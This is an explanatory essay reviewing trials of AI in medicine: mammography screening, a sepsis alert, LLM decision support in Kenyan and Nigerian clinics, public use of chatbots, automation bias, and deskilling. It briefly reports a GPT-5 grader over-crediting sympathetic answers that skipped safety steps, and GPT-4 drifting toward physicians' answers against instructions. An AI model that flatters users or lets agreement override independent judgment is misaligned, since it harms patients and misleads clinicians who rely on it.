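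Researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to the two kinds of screening between April 2021 and December 2022. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports that radiologists found 338 cancers among 53,043 women in the AI group and 262 among 52,872 women in the other. They recalled 1,110 and 1,027 women for further tests, and the number of false alarms was almost the same, at 772 and 765. The AI group needed 61,248 readings, 44 percent fewer than the other group's 109,692. The Swedish Cancer Society, the country's regional cancer centres and the government funded the trial.

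Finding more cancers at screening does not always help patients, because some would never have caused symptoms. The trial's main outcome was therefore the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without.

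Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, calculate that the AI group's interval cancer rate was 0.88 times the other group's, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers had decided in advance to accept a rate up to 20 percent higher, and the whole interval lies below that limit. The trial is therefore good evidence that AI-supported screening does not miss many more cancers, but it is not good evidence for the university's headline, "Fewer missed cancer cases". An expert panel also notes, in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, that the fall was not statistically significant.

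The difference in sensitivity was significant. Gommers and colleagues put it at 80.5 percent with AI and 73.8 percent without, which follows from the counts:

with AI: 338 / (338 + 82) = 80.5 percent

without AI: 262 / (262 + 93) = 73.8 percent

But the AI group had 420 cancers in total and the other group 355, although random assignment should have given both groups about the same number at the start. Chance may explain part of the difference. The other extra cancers are presumably ones that standard screening would have found in a later round or that would never have caused problems, and both kinds raise the sensitivity figure. Researchers would need longer follow-up to tell how many lives, if any, the earlier diagnoses save.

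Even so, MASAI is strong evidence against the claim that software must understand disease to benefit patients safely. The program only had to rank images by risk and mark suspicious areas. Radiologists, who know what a tumour is and what a recall means for a woman, did everything else.

The same kind of tool can behave differently in a new place. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes tests of Google's mammography system in Britain's National Health Service. On 115,973 past mammograms, it detected 54.1 percent of cancers, compared with 43.7 percent for the first human reader. The researchers then ran it at 12 sites on 9,266 new cases, without letting it affect anyone's care, and found that the new data differed enough from the old that they would have had to reset the system's threshold.

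### A sepsis alarm that did badly

Most hospitals that used the sepsis model from Epic, a large American supplier of electronic health records, had no such warning. The model was a weighted-sum risk score that Epic developed on records from 2013 to 2015. It recalculated each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes, and hundreds of American hospitals had it.

In 2021, Wong, Otles and colleagues published *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, a test of Epic's sepsis model at the University of Michigan's hospital. They worked for the university and its hospital, not for Epic. The test used the records of 38,455 hospital stays in 2018 and 2019, of which 2,552 involved sepsis. Epic had reported an AUC of at least 0.76, but at Michigan it was 0.63, where guessing would give 0.5.

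At the alert threshold the researchers examined, the model flagged 6,971 stays, of which only 843 (about 12 percent) involved sepsis. It missed the other 1,709 sepsis cases, or two thirds of the total. The share of correct alerts is low partly because sepsis is uncommon, but that does not explain the missed cases. In only 183 cases did the model flag a patient with sepsis whose doctors had not given antibiotics promptly, so its alerts would seldom have given doctors useful information they had not already acted on.

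One of the model's inputs was whether a doctor had ordered antibiotics. Doctors order antibiotics because they suspect an infection, so the model's predictions were partly based on what doctors already suspected. Kamran and colleagues, also at Michigan, measured this effect in 2024. The model's AUC was 0.87 for predictions from the whole hospital stay, 0.62 for those made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 0.53 for those made before a doctor ordered a blood culture.

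This resembles the pneumonia model that treated asthma as protective, since in both cases the records reflected what doctors had done as well as how ill the patients were. Anyone who understood why doctors order antibiotics could have questioned that input. That person could have been a developer, and an earlier independent test could have revealed the poor performance without anyone understanding sepsis. The case therefore supports requiring external validation at least as strongly as it supports requiring understanding. Wong and colleagues recorded missed warnings and needless alerts, but they did not measure whether any patient died or became sicker because of the model.

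### An LLM that improved the notes

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most patients there see a clinical officer, who has three years of academic training and a year's internship. Penda's tool, AI Consult, sends the officer's notes to OpenAI's GPT-4o each time she finishes an important part of the record, such as the diagnosis. The model returns a green, yellow or red signal. The officer must acknowledge a red alert but can overrule it.

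*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared clinicians who had an AI decision support tool with colleagues at the same clinics who did not. The study covered 39,849 visits at 15 clinics between January and April 2025. A panel of 108 physicians rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had used the tool. In the main study period, clinicians with the tool made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors. OpenAI paid for the study, took part in the analysis and selected the physicians on the panel.

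The published figures imply that the panel found treatment errors in about 57 percent of visits without the tool and 49 percent with it. But when Penda called patients eight days later, only 4.3 percent of those treated without the tool and 3.8 percent of those treated with it said they were not feeling better. The difference between the two groups could be due to chance, and fewer than 40 percent of patients answered.

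Errors can be much more common than bad outcomes because many illnesses in primary care get better even with imperfect treatment. The ratings were also uncertain, since two physicians judging the same visit agreed only moderately more often than chance. The panel saw only the records, and clinicians with the tool wrote longer notes, so some of the apparent improvement in care may just reflect better documentation.

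Patients' own reports are also an imperfect check. Korom and colleagues found that patients who had received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9 percent) than those who had received only appropriate ones (12.3 percent). Perhaps people who leave with a prescription feel looked after.

Staff filed 12 patient safety reports during the study, and none described a patient harmed by the tool's advice. In three cases in the AI group, the tool failed to suggest a safer course. In one of these, a clinician prescribed a drug that is unsafe in early pregnancy. Two patients died. One was an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen whose clinician had access to the tool. GPT-4o had generated several red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the child's breathing, but the alerts did not yet display reliably, so nobody knows whether the clinician saw them. The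 other was a young adult with chest pain in the group without the tool. The software had flagged the danger, but clinicians in that group could not see its warnings. A model that understood medicine better would not have helped either patient, because the software had already generated the relevant warning.

### The randomised trial and what happened to patients

PATH (2025), a global health organisation, announced a randomised controlled trial of Penda's tool. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues) reports the results. The researchers, three of whom work for Penda, randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. According to Michigan Public (2026), the tool used GPT-4o, which was about two years old when the results appeared.

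An expert panel judged whether each patient's treatment had failed within 14 days. It had failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with the tool (2.2 percent) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0 percent). After the researchers adjusted for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure with the tool were 0.77 times the odds without it. The adjustment probably reversed the direction of the difference because patients were spread unevenly across the clinics. One clinic supplied 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the other. The confidence interval ran from 0.55 to 1.08, so the result is compatible with either a useful benefit or no benefit.

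Reviewers again gave higher ratings to the notes, diagnoses and treatment plans of clinicians who had the tool. But the researchers found no difference in how often clinicians used antibiotics correctly, prescribed malaria drugs wrongly or diagnosed high blood pressure. Reviewers considered 42 of 1,000 red alerts at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. An independent review attributed none of the 33 serious adverse events, including six deaths, to the tool.

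A clinician named Njeri told Michigan Public that the tool had led her to refer a child whose condition she would otherwise have missed. Her account is compatible with the trial's result because, if such cases are rare, the tool can help a few patients greatly without visibly changing the failure rate among thousands, most of whom would have recovered anyway.

*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap between notes and patients, based on 660 patient visits at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria, from January to May 2025. A community health worker examined each patient, wrote a care plan and revised it after an LLM had commented. A physician then independently examined and treated the same patient, so the LLM's advice could not hurt anyone. The Gates Foundation and the World Bank paid for the study, which has not been peer-reviewed.

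The health workers changed their prescriptions for 54 percent of patients after reading the LLM's comments, and nearly all of them found the comments helpful. Academic physicians who read the notes preferred the revised plans. The physicians who had examined the patients themselves saw little or no improvement. For this comparison, the researchers used only the 491 visits in which they had properly concealed which plan was which. There were fewer needless malaria tests but more needless tests for anaemia and urinary infections.

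This is a good reason to distrust studies that judge an LLM's help only from written records. As in the Utah pilot, a reviewer who sees only the record cannot tell whether it is complete. When Abaluck and colleagues gave the LLM the symptoms that the physician had recorded, its comments improved, but this closed only a small part of the gap between the health workers' plans and the physicians'. Missing facts therefore explained only part of the gap, and the rest could reflect weak medical reasoning, poor knowledge of local practice, or health workers choosing the wrong advice to follow.

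### LLMs that did well until people used them

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a 2026 study led by Andrew Bean at the University of Oxford, reports the largest drop from a model's performance alone to its performance in use. Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 people in Britain written medical scenarios and asked them to name conditions that could explain the symptoms and to choose a level of care, from self-care to calling an ambulance. They randomly assigned each person to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, all models from 2024, or whatever the person would normally use at home, such as a search engine.

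The models named a relevant condition 94.9 percent of the time and the right level of care 56.3 percent when the researchers gave them the scenarios directly. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5 percent of cases and chose the right level of care in less than 44.2 percent. They did no better than the people without an LLM.

Users often left out important details, and the models did not always ask for them. The models often mentioned a relevant condition, but users failed to pick it out from the other suggestions. Two users described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words, but one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

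Of these cases, this one offers the best evidence that a lack of understanding can lead to worse decisions. The models lacked something closer to clinical understanding than to knowledge of disease. A good doctor notices when a patient has not said how quickly a headache began, and checks that she has understood the most important advice. Penda's clinics also used GPT-4o, but there a clinical officer had already questioned and examined the patient and could judge what the model wrote. The results suggest that the same model needs more understanding when its user has less, although the comparison is loose because the two studies measured very different things.

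The Oxford study shows that people make poor choices with these models, but it did not measure injuries. Its participants were not ill, and someone with a real headache might describe it more fully or more anxiously. Bean and colleagues also found that neither scores on medical exam questions nor conversations with simulated patients predicted the failures, so a developer could have run both kinds of test without discovering the problem.

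### Why these cases cannot rule out a link

MASAI refutes the claim that a tool without understanding can never help patients safely. Neither MASAI nor the other cases can show that understanding makes no difference, because the tools also differed in almost every other way.

| Study | Software | Who acted on the output | What researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| MASAI | Image model | Radiologists | Cancers found at and after screening |
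| Epic validation | Weighted sum | Nobody, for the purposes of the test | Whether high scores came before sepsis |
| Penda trial | GPT-4o | Clinical officers | Treatment failure within 14 days |
| Kano clinics | LLM | Health workers, whose plans nobody carried out | Physicians' ratings and laboratory tests |
| Oxford study | Three LLMs | Members of the public | Choices in written scenarios |

If Transpara did better than Epic's model, the reason could be its understanding, but it could just as well be that mammograms vary less than hospital records or that a radiologist read every image. None of the researchers measured the software's understanding. Skilled people may also hide the effect of poor understanding by correcting the software's mistakes, in which case patients would be harmed if a hospital removed those people.

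Trials can also miss rare harms. If none of n patients suffers a particular harm, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as about 3/n. For the 4,693 patients in the AI group of Agweyu and colleagues' trial, that is about 1 in 1,560. Penda has about 400,000 visits a year, so a harm at that rate would affect more than 250 patients annually. Harms caused by a lack of understanding may well be this rare, since they are most likely in unusual cases.

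Feier, Kocaman and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Domain Red Teaming Framework for Safety, Robustness, and Fairness Evaluation*, deliberately looked for rare failures. Red teaming means trying to make a system fail before it is in use. They gave 11 models 690 invented scenarios, some with misleading details or missing facts, and recorded each model's worst score as well as its average. Claude Opus 4.1 averaged 0.973 out of 1 but scored zero at least once. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much older model, averaged 0.887 but never fell below 0.53. A hospital most concerned about the worst case might rank the two differently from one that looked at averages.

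A ranking by worst score is fragile because it can depend on one answer out of 690. GPT-5, one of the models tested, did most of the scoring, and people reviewed only about a tenth of the answers. They often lowered scores in cases of chest pain, suicidal thoughts or drug interactions, where GPT-5 had given too much credit to sympathetic answers that left out a necessary safety step. The researchers work for John Snow Labs, which sells medical AI software. Their evidence shows that averages can hide serious failures, but not how often patients would encounter one.

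Most research on medical LLMs is even further from patients. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif, 2026) analysed 11,628 records published between January 2023 and June 2026. Only 296, or 2.5 percent, were trials or observational studies, including 84 randomised controlled trials. Of the 678 records on LLM agents and groups of agents, which can act with the least human involvement, seven were trials or observational studies.

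The models in these studies are also getting older. The average age of the newest model a study named, measured at the study's publication, rose from about four months to eighteen. Of the randomised trials that named a model, 62 percent had tested a family that its developer had stopped updating. A trial of GPT-4o, whether disappointing or reassuring, is therefore weak evidence about what the best models of late 2026 would do.

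Bin Tareaf and colleagues attribute the use of outdated models more to researchers' choices than to the length of trials, because trials of model families still in development were no further behind than other studies. But their method assumes that a study naming GPT-4 used the newest GPT-4 release available on the day of publication, even if the trial had started two years earlier. This makes slow trials of current families look up to date, so the length of trials may matter more than they conclude. They also searched only one database and identified models from titles and abstracts.

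### A study that could test the link

To test whether poor understanding itself harms patients, researchers would need to vary understanding while keeping average accuracy the same. They could do this in five steps.

1. Measure the accuracy of many models on ordinary cases from the records of the clinics where the study will take place.
2. Give the same models tests of comprehension. For example, change one step of a disease process and ask what follows, add a false clinical claim, or leave out a fact that a doctor would ask about.
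3. Choose two models with equal accuracy on ordinary cases but very different comprehension scores.
4. Randomly assign clinicians to one model or the other, with the same screens, instructions and alert thresholds, and without telling them which model they have.
5. Have physicians who examine the patients themselves count the harmful errors, and follow the patients to see how they fare.

If understanding matters, clinicians using the model that failed the comprehension tests should make more harmful errors than the other group, with the largest difference in unusual cases. The two groups should do about equally well if only average accuracy matters.

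Such a trial would have to be large. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between two error rates, p₁ and p₂, at the usual level of significance, each group needs roughly this many patients:

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

If harmful errors affected 2 percent of patients with one model and 1.5 percent with the other, each group would need about 10,800 patients, more than twice as many as in each group of the Penda trial. The real number would be higher because patients of the same clinician tend to receive similar care. Researchers could begin with actors playing patients with unusual cases. If the error rates in those cases were 20 and 15 percent, about 900 consultations per group would be enough, and no patient would be at risk. A version with members of the public could follow the design of Bean and colleagues' experiment.

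Suitable models may be hard to find, since models that do better on comprehension tests usually do better on ordinary cases too. Developers could instead train two versions of one model, giving one extra practice on altered cases, until both reached the same score on ordinary cases.

People would still disagree about how to interpret a positive result. Someone who thinks medical software must understand medicine would say that poor understanding had harmed patients. London could answer that the comprehension tests were better tests of reliability because they covered situations that the ordinary cases left out. A hospital could act on the result without settling that disagreement, since under either interpretation it should add the comprehension tests to those it runs before buying a model.

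## Can clinicians catch the errors of a system they rely on?

Comprehension tests will not expose every error before a hospital buys a model, so someone has to notice the rest. Three of the four views rely on people to do this; the exception is the view that the software itself must understand medicine.

But a reviewer can also add errors, by replacing a correct output with a wrong one.

### When review removes more errors than it adds

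Suppose a system assesses 1,000 cases and gets 100 wrong. A clinician reviews every case and corrects half of the errors, leaving 50. She also wrongly overrides 5 percent of the 900 correct outputs, which adds 45 errors. The total is now 95, so her review has removed a net five errors. A hospital that counted only her corrections would credit her with 50.

More generally, let e be the share of outputs that are wrong, c the share of wrong outputs that the clinician corrects, and s the share of correct outputs that she changes to wrong ones.

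share of errors after review = e(1 − c) + (1 − e)s

Review helps if this is smaller than e, which simplifies to

e × c > (1 − e) × s

So she must correct more errors than she introduces. Solving for e gives e > s / (s + c). For this clinician, the break-even point is 0.05 / 0.55, or about 9.1 percent.

If she used a better system that erred in only 20 of the 1,000 cases, she would correct 10 of those errors and spoil 49 of the 980 correct outputs. That would leave 59 errors, almost three times as many as the software made alone. Her skill would be the same, but she would have far fewer errors to find and slightly more correct outputs to spoil. To avoid increasing the total number of errors, she would have to spoil no more than 10 of the 980 correct outputs, or about 1 percent.

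A real clinician would probably adapt to a better system. She might override it less often, which would lower s, but she might also check it less carefully, which would lower c. The formula also gives all errors equal weight. Reviewing the better system would still be worthwhile if the average error she corrected would have done more than 4.9 times as much harm as the average error she introduced. This could happen if most of the errors she corrected were missed bleeds and most of those she introduced were unnecessary scans.

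The calculation compares reviewed software with software alone, whereas most trials compare doctors who have software with doctors who don't.

### Physicians with a better answer available

Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, randomly assigned 50 American physicians to diagnose written cases with or without GPT-4. Both groups could use their usual resources, such as Google. Each physician had an hour for up to six cases. The cases came from real patients and had never been published, so GPT-4 could not have seen them in training. Graders who did not know which group an answer came from scored the possible diagnoses, the findings for and against each, the final diagnosis and the proposed next steps.

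The physicians' median score was 76 percent with GPT-4 and 74 percent without it. The estimated difference was 2 points, with a confidence interval from −4 to 8, so the trial rules out a large benefit but not a modest one. GPT-4 working alone had a median score of 92 percent, well above that of the physicians who could consult it.

The comparison with GPT-4 alone makes the model look somewhat better than it is. The researchers refined the prompt for those runs over several attempts, while the physicians wrote their prompts however they liked. The scoring also gave credit for writing out the evidence, which is easier for software than for a doctor with about ten minutes per case. A score of 92 percent therefore doesn't mean GPT-4 named the right disease in 92 percent of cases.

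In a related trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, 92 physicians decided what to do for patients in five written cases that often had no single right answer. GPT-4 raised their scores by 6.5 points, according to *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, and they spent about two minutes longer on each case. Perhaps doctors find it easier to add a suggestion to a plan than to give up a diagnosis, but the two trials also differed in their cases and scoring.

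Doctors who used a newer model were still less accurate than the model alone. Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026), in *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, gave difficult kidney cases to 97 doctors, most of them kidney specialists in France. One group worked unaided. Doctors in the other group wrote down their own diagnoses, saw a fixed suggestion from GPT-5 and could then revise their answers. The right diagnosis was among a doctor's top three in 37.2 percent of cases without the model and 57.5 percent with it. GPT-5 alone scored 77.1 percent.

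By these figures, doctors did much better with GPT-5's suggestions than without them, but much worse than GPT-5 alone. In 1,000 such cases, GPT-5 alone would be wrong in 229, and doctors who had seen its suggestions would be wrong in 425. The doctors must therefore have failed to adopt GPT-5's correct answer in at least 196 cases, about a quarter of the 771 it got right, and in more than that if they corrected any of its errors.

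Bentegeac and colleagues also counted how often doctors revised their answers. When the doctor's first answer was wrong and GPT-5 was right, doctors corrected 85 of 178 answers. They changed only one of 69 correct first answers to a wrong one after seeing a wrong suggestion. That is reassuring, but the 69 probably include cases in which GPT-5 agreed with the doctor, so doctors may have seen bad advice in fewer than 69 cases. The unaided group also could not consult other resources, which may exaggerate the benefit of the model.

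In these trials, ignoring good advice hurt doctors' performance more than following bad advice did. But the models were usually right, so doctors rarely received bad advice. To measure how well doctors catch errors, researchers have to deliberately add errors to the advice.

### Deliberately wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course on what LLMs can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to consult recommendations from GPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the cases. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70 percent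 in both groups consulted the model.

Physicians given error-free advice scored 84.9 percent on average, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3 percent. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points. If the errors affected only the three altered cases, the physicians lost about 28 points on each of those.

Automation bias may not explain all of this loss. The comparison group received correct advice on all six cases, so even a physician who spotted every planted error would have had less help. The trial had no group without the model, so we cannot tell whether advice that is wrong half the time is worse than no advice.

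Radiologists have shown a larger effect. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, with a suggested grade for each. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had chosen them, making the first ten correct to build trust and 12 of the other 40 wrong.

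| Radiologists' experience | Correct grade when the suggestion was right | Correct grade when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The last column is c in the formula, the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer corrected, and s is 100 minus the middle column. For the most experienced radiologists, c is 0.455 and s is 0.177, so their review would reduce errors only if the software were wrong more than 28 percent of the time. For the least experienced, the software would have to be wrong more than half the time.

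These thresholds are probably too high for real screening. Some of the disagreements may have been between neighbouring grades that lead to the same care, and no patient's health depended on the answer. An error rate of 12 in 40 is also far above that of programs in clinical use. Still, experience helped the radiologists but fell far short of protecting them fully.

Software can also mislead a reader by failing to mark a cancer. In another study that Sánchez describes, ten readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 mammograms with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the software missed, their median sensitivity was 71 percent unaided and 39 percent with the software. Because the same people read the images both ways, this is more direct evidence that faulty software can be worse than no software. The study was small, and the researchers had deliberately included unusually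 many software errors. In the MASAI trial, which took place in ordinary screening, any such loss of attention was evidently too small to raise the number of interval cancers.

A doctor and the software can reach the same wrong answer independently. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) found a way to measure how often the two would agree even if the doctor didn't see the software's suggestions. Thirteen Spanish family doctors carried out 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients while an assistant built on GPT-4o listened and suggested diagnoses. The doctors could see the suggestions in only some of the consultations.

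When the software's suggestion was wrong, doctors who could see it gave the same diagnosis in 55.8 percent of consultations, compared with 38.8 percent for doctors who could not see it. Most of the apparent deference may therefore have been mistakes the doctors would have made anyway, and the remaining difference of 17 percentage points could be due to chance. Seeing the suggestions raised the doctors' overall accuracy from 62.3 to 74.6 percent, although they had no other diagnostic aids in either condition. Medsys AI, which makes the assistant, is among the authors' affiliations.

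Mistakes that a doctor and a model share are hard to catch through review. A misleading symptom can lead both to the same wrong diagnosis, and the doctor then has no reason to object to the model's answer. Warning her about automation bias won't help then, because she isn't deferring to the model.

### Combined performance, explanations and feedback

Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, looked for synergy, where a person and a system together outperform the better of the two alone. The kidney doctors improved with GPT-5 but fell short of synergy, because GPT-5 alone did better. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, a reanalysis of the meta-analysis's 74 studies, summarises the original main finding that, on average, combinations did not outperform the better of the two. This average covers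 many kinds of task, so it doesn't predict the result in any one clinic, but a hospital shouldn't assume that clinicians using good software will do better than either would alone.

Explanations give doctors more to check, but they may add little to doctors' accuracy. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a test in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans unaided, then with an AI prediction, then with a saliency map as well. The prediction raised their accuracy from 82.5 to 87.7 percent. Adding the map raised it to 88.5 percent, a gain small enough to be chance. A radiologist or surgeon may learn little from a map that marks a region she was already looking at.

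In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, lists of possible diagnoses from LLMs improved the performance of less experienced physicians but not of specialists. Biased responses removed much of the improvement, and step-by-step reasoning or further analysis from the models did not restore it.

The reanalysis of the 74 studies offers a possible reason why explanations often help less than expected. In most of the experiments, participants never learned whether their answers were right. Explanations were associated with positive synergy in studies that gave participants this feedback and with negative synergy in studies that did not. If feedback is the cause, people need to see which explanations accompany correct answers before they can use explanations to judge new answers. But this pattern comes from comparing studies that may have differed in other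 ways, and the paper calls for experiments that vary feedback directly.

Clinicians often get little feedback on their decisions. An emergency doctor who sends home a patient with a headache may never learn the final diagnosis, and without it she can't tell whether the software's explanation deserved her trust. A hospital could provide some of this feedback by sending doctors the outcomes of cases in which they overruled the software, along with some in which they accepted its advice. Sending only the software's dramatic failures would teach them to distrust it too much.

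### Loss of skill

A clinician who catches half of a system's errors today may catch fewer after a few years of using it. The most direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Software can mark suspected growths during the examination. Sánchez cites a randomised trial of 685 patients in which doctors found at least one adenoma in 54.8 percent of patients examined with the software and 40.4 percent of those examined without it. Later studies of ordinary practice have cast doubt on the benefit, according to *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*.

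In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues examined whether doctors' unaided performance changed after four Polish centres introduced such software. They compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without it in the three months before and the three months after. The doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients before (28.4 percent) and 145 of 648 after (22.4 percent). At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 184 of the later patients.

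Sánchez's main criticism is that nobody assigned patients or doctors at random. The patients, the season or other conditions at the centres may have changed between the two periods. The arrival of the software could also have changed which patients were examined without it. For instance, if doctors began to save the software for people they thought most likely to have adenomas, the detection rate among the rest would fall without any loss of skill. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for several possible differences and still found an association with exposure to AI, but they could adjust only for what they had recorded.

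Three months is also too short to tell a lasting loss of skill from a temporary change of habit. A doctor used to waiting for a marker on the screen may search less actively when it is absent, then recover within weeks. The study justifies further research, but it is a poor basis for estimating how much skill doctors lose. A better study would randomly assign doctors to use the software or not, then test both groups without it at intervals over several years.

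Even a modest drop in the share of errors a clinician corrects could mean that her review adds more errors than it removes. In the example with 100 errors, suppose that share falls from 50 to 40 percent and nothing else changes. She would leave 60 errors uncorrected and add 45 of her own, for a total of 105, which is more than the software made without her.

### Changing how doctors see the advice

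One remedy is to have physicians form a judgement before they see the software's answer. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, tested this with 70 American physicians and a version of GPT-4 instructed to compare the physician's answer with its own and comment on both. Some physicians saw the model's answer first. Others worked alone with their usual resources, submitted their answers to the model and then revised them.

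Physicians who saw the model first scored 85 percent. Those who judged first scored 75 percent on their own and 82 percent after consulting the model. The difference between 85 and 82 percent could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, though, those who saw the model first scored 8.9 points higher, the opposite of what one would expect if judging first protected doctors from the model's errors. Everett and colleagues give the model's own score as 87 percent in their results and 90 percent in their abstract.

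Both groups gained more from GPT-4 than the physicians in Goh and colleagues' trial did, although the case format and scoring were the same. The structured comparison of the two opinions may explain the difference, but the physicians were also different people and a year had passed. The later trial included no planted errors, so it did not test whether judging the case first would have protected the physicians from wrong advice.

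The transcripts also suggested that the model did not always analyse each case independently before considering the physician's answers, although the researchers had told it to. A second opinion that drifts towards the doctor's will be least useful when the doctor is wrong. Engineers can prevent this drift by withholding the doctor's answers until the model has produced its own. The fixed suggestions in the kidney trial also prevented it.

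A test with planted errors provides better support for showing doctors how uncertain the advice is. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 trained physicians diagnosed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. Half the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on benchmark tests and, for each case, a numerical rating with a coloured traffic light. The rating was averaged across three LLMs from different families. Physicians with these cues scored 7.6 points higher than those without them (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

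This is promising evidence from a recent model, but the trial tested the cues together, so we don't know which of them helped. The planted errors may also have been unusually easy for other models to detect, because researchers inserted them by hand and the three rating models had no particular tendency to make the same mistakes. When a model makes an error itself, others trained on similar text may make the same error and rate it as correct. A trial using the model's own errors would be a harder and more useful test.

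The evidence for training is weaker than its popularity suggests. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports a trial that 58 physicians in Pakistan completed after a course on AI. Those with an LLM scored 71.4 percent and those without one scored 42.6 percent. This gain was much bigger than American physicians got from GPT-4, but the low score without the LLM left more room for improvement. Both groups had also taken the course, so the difference measures the effect of having the LLM rather than the effect of the training. Even after the course, physicians with the LLM scored 11.5 points below the LLM alone. The physicians misled by errors planted in GPT-4o's output had also had 20 hours of training, but that trial had no untrained group either, so it can't show whether the training reduced the damage.

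In *Understanding the Inner Workings of Large Language Models in Medicine*, Fuellen, Jarchow and Põder (2026) recommend teaching clinicians how LLMs work. For example, a doctor who knows that models do worse on subjects that are rare in their training data might be more suspicious of advice about a rare disease. This is plausible, but Fuellen and colleagues got their examples by prompting an OpenAI model and did not test any clinicians. They present the benefits as hypotheses for others to study.

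### Reviewing only some cases

Since review can add errors, a hospital might do better by reviewing only the cases in which the chance of an error is above the break-even point, s / (s + c).

The system that made 100 errors in 1,000 cases might mark 100 of those cases as uncertain, including 60 of the errors. If the clinician reviews only the marked cases, she corrects 30 of the 60 errors and wrongly changes 2 of the 40 correct outputs. That leaves 72 errors, compared with 95 when she reviewed everything. The error rate in the other 900 cases is about 4.4 percent, below her break-even point of 9.1 percent, so her review there would add more errors than it removed.

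She would also have more time for each case, which might raise c, but knowing that a case is doubtful might also make her more likely to override correct outputs. Selecting cases at random would have little direct effect. If she reviewed a random tenth, she would see about 10 errors, correct 5 and add 4 or 5. The monthly checks planned for Utah's prescription renewals are worth keeping because a random sample helps estimate how often the software is wrong, but they will not catch most errors.

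The MASAI trial is the best test so far of using software to direct human effort, because the software's risk score determined which mammograms a second radiologist read. But every mammogram still had at least one human reader, so the trial does not show what would happen if nobody read the low-risk ones.

Selective review also depends on the software marking the right cases. In the example, 40 errors reach patients because the system did not mark them as uncertain, and these may include some of the worst. A confidence score from MYCIN would probably have marked its advice on cholera as safe, because the score would have been based on the same incomplete knowledge as the advice. To catch such errors, a hospital needs information from outside the system, such as a blood test, a separate record or a report from a nurse who has just seen the patient.

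## Who answers for harm when a decision was shared?

When software gives bad advice and nobody catches it, the injured patient may want an explanation, an apology, money for her care or assurance that it won't happen again. She may have to get these from different people. Philosophers have mostly asked who deserves blame, and courts who must pay.

### Matthias's argument for a responsibility gap

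The term "responsibility gap" comes from Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004), which starts with ordinary objects. If a candle burns normally and sets fire to a house, we blame the person who lit it, but if the candle explodes, we blame the manufacturer. A machine's instructions describe how it will behave, which gives the user control over it. By switching it on, the user accepts responsibility for what it does as long as it behaves as described. Matthias thinks learning machines disrupt this division of responsibility.

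1. We can fairly hold a person responsible for an outcome only if she knew the relevant facts and had control over what happened.
2. A learning machine changes its own rules while people are using it.
3. So its manufacturer cannot predict or control what it will do in a particular case, and neither can its user.
4. So nobody meets the conditions for responsibility for some of the harm that learning machines cause.

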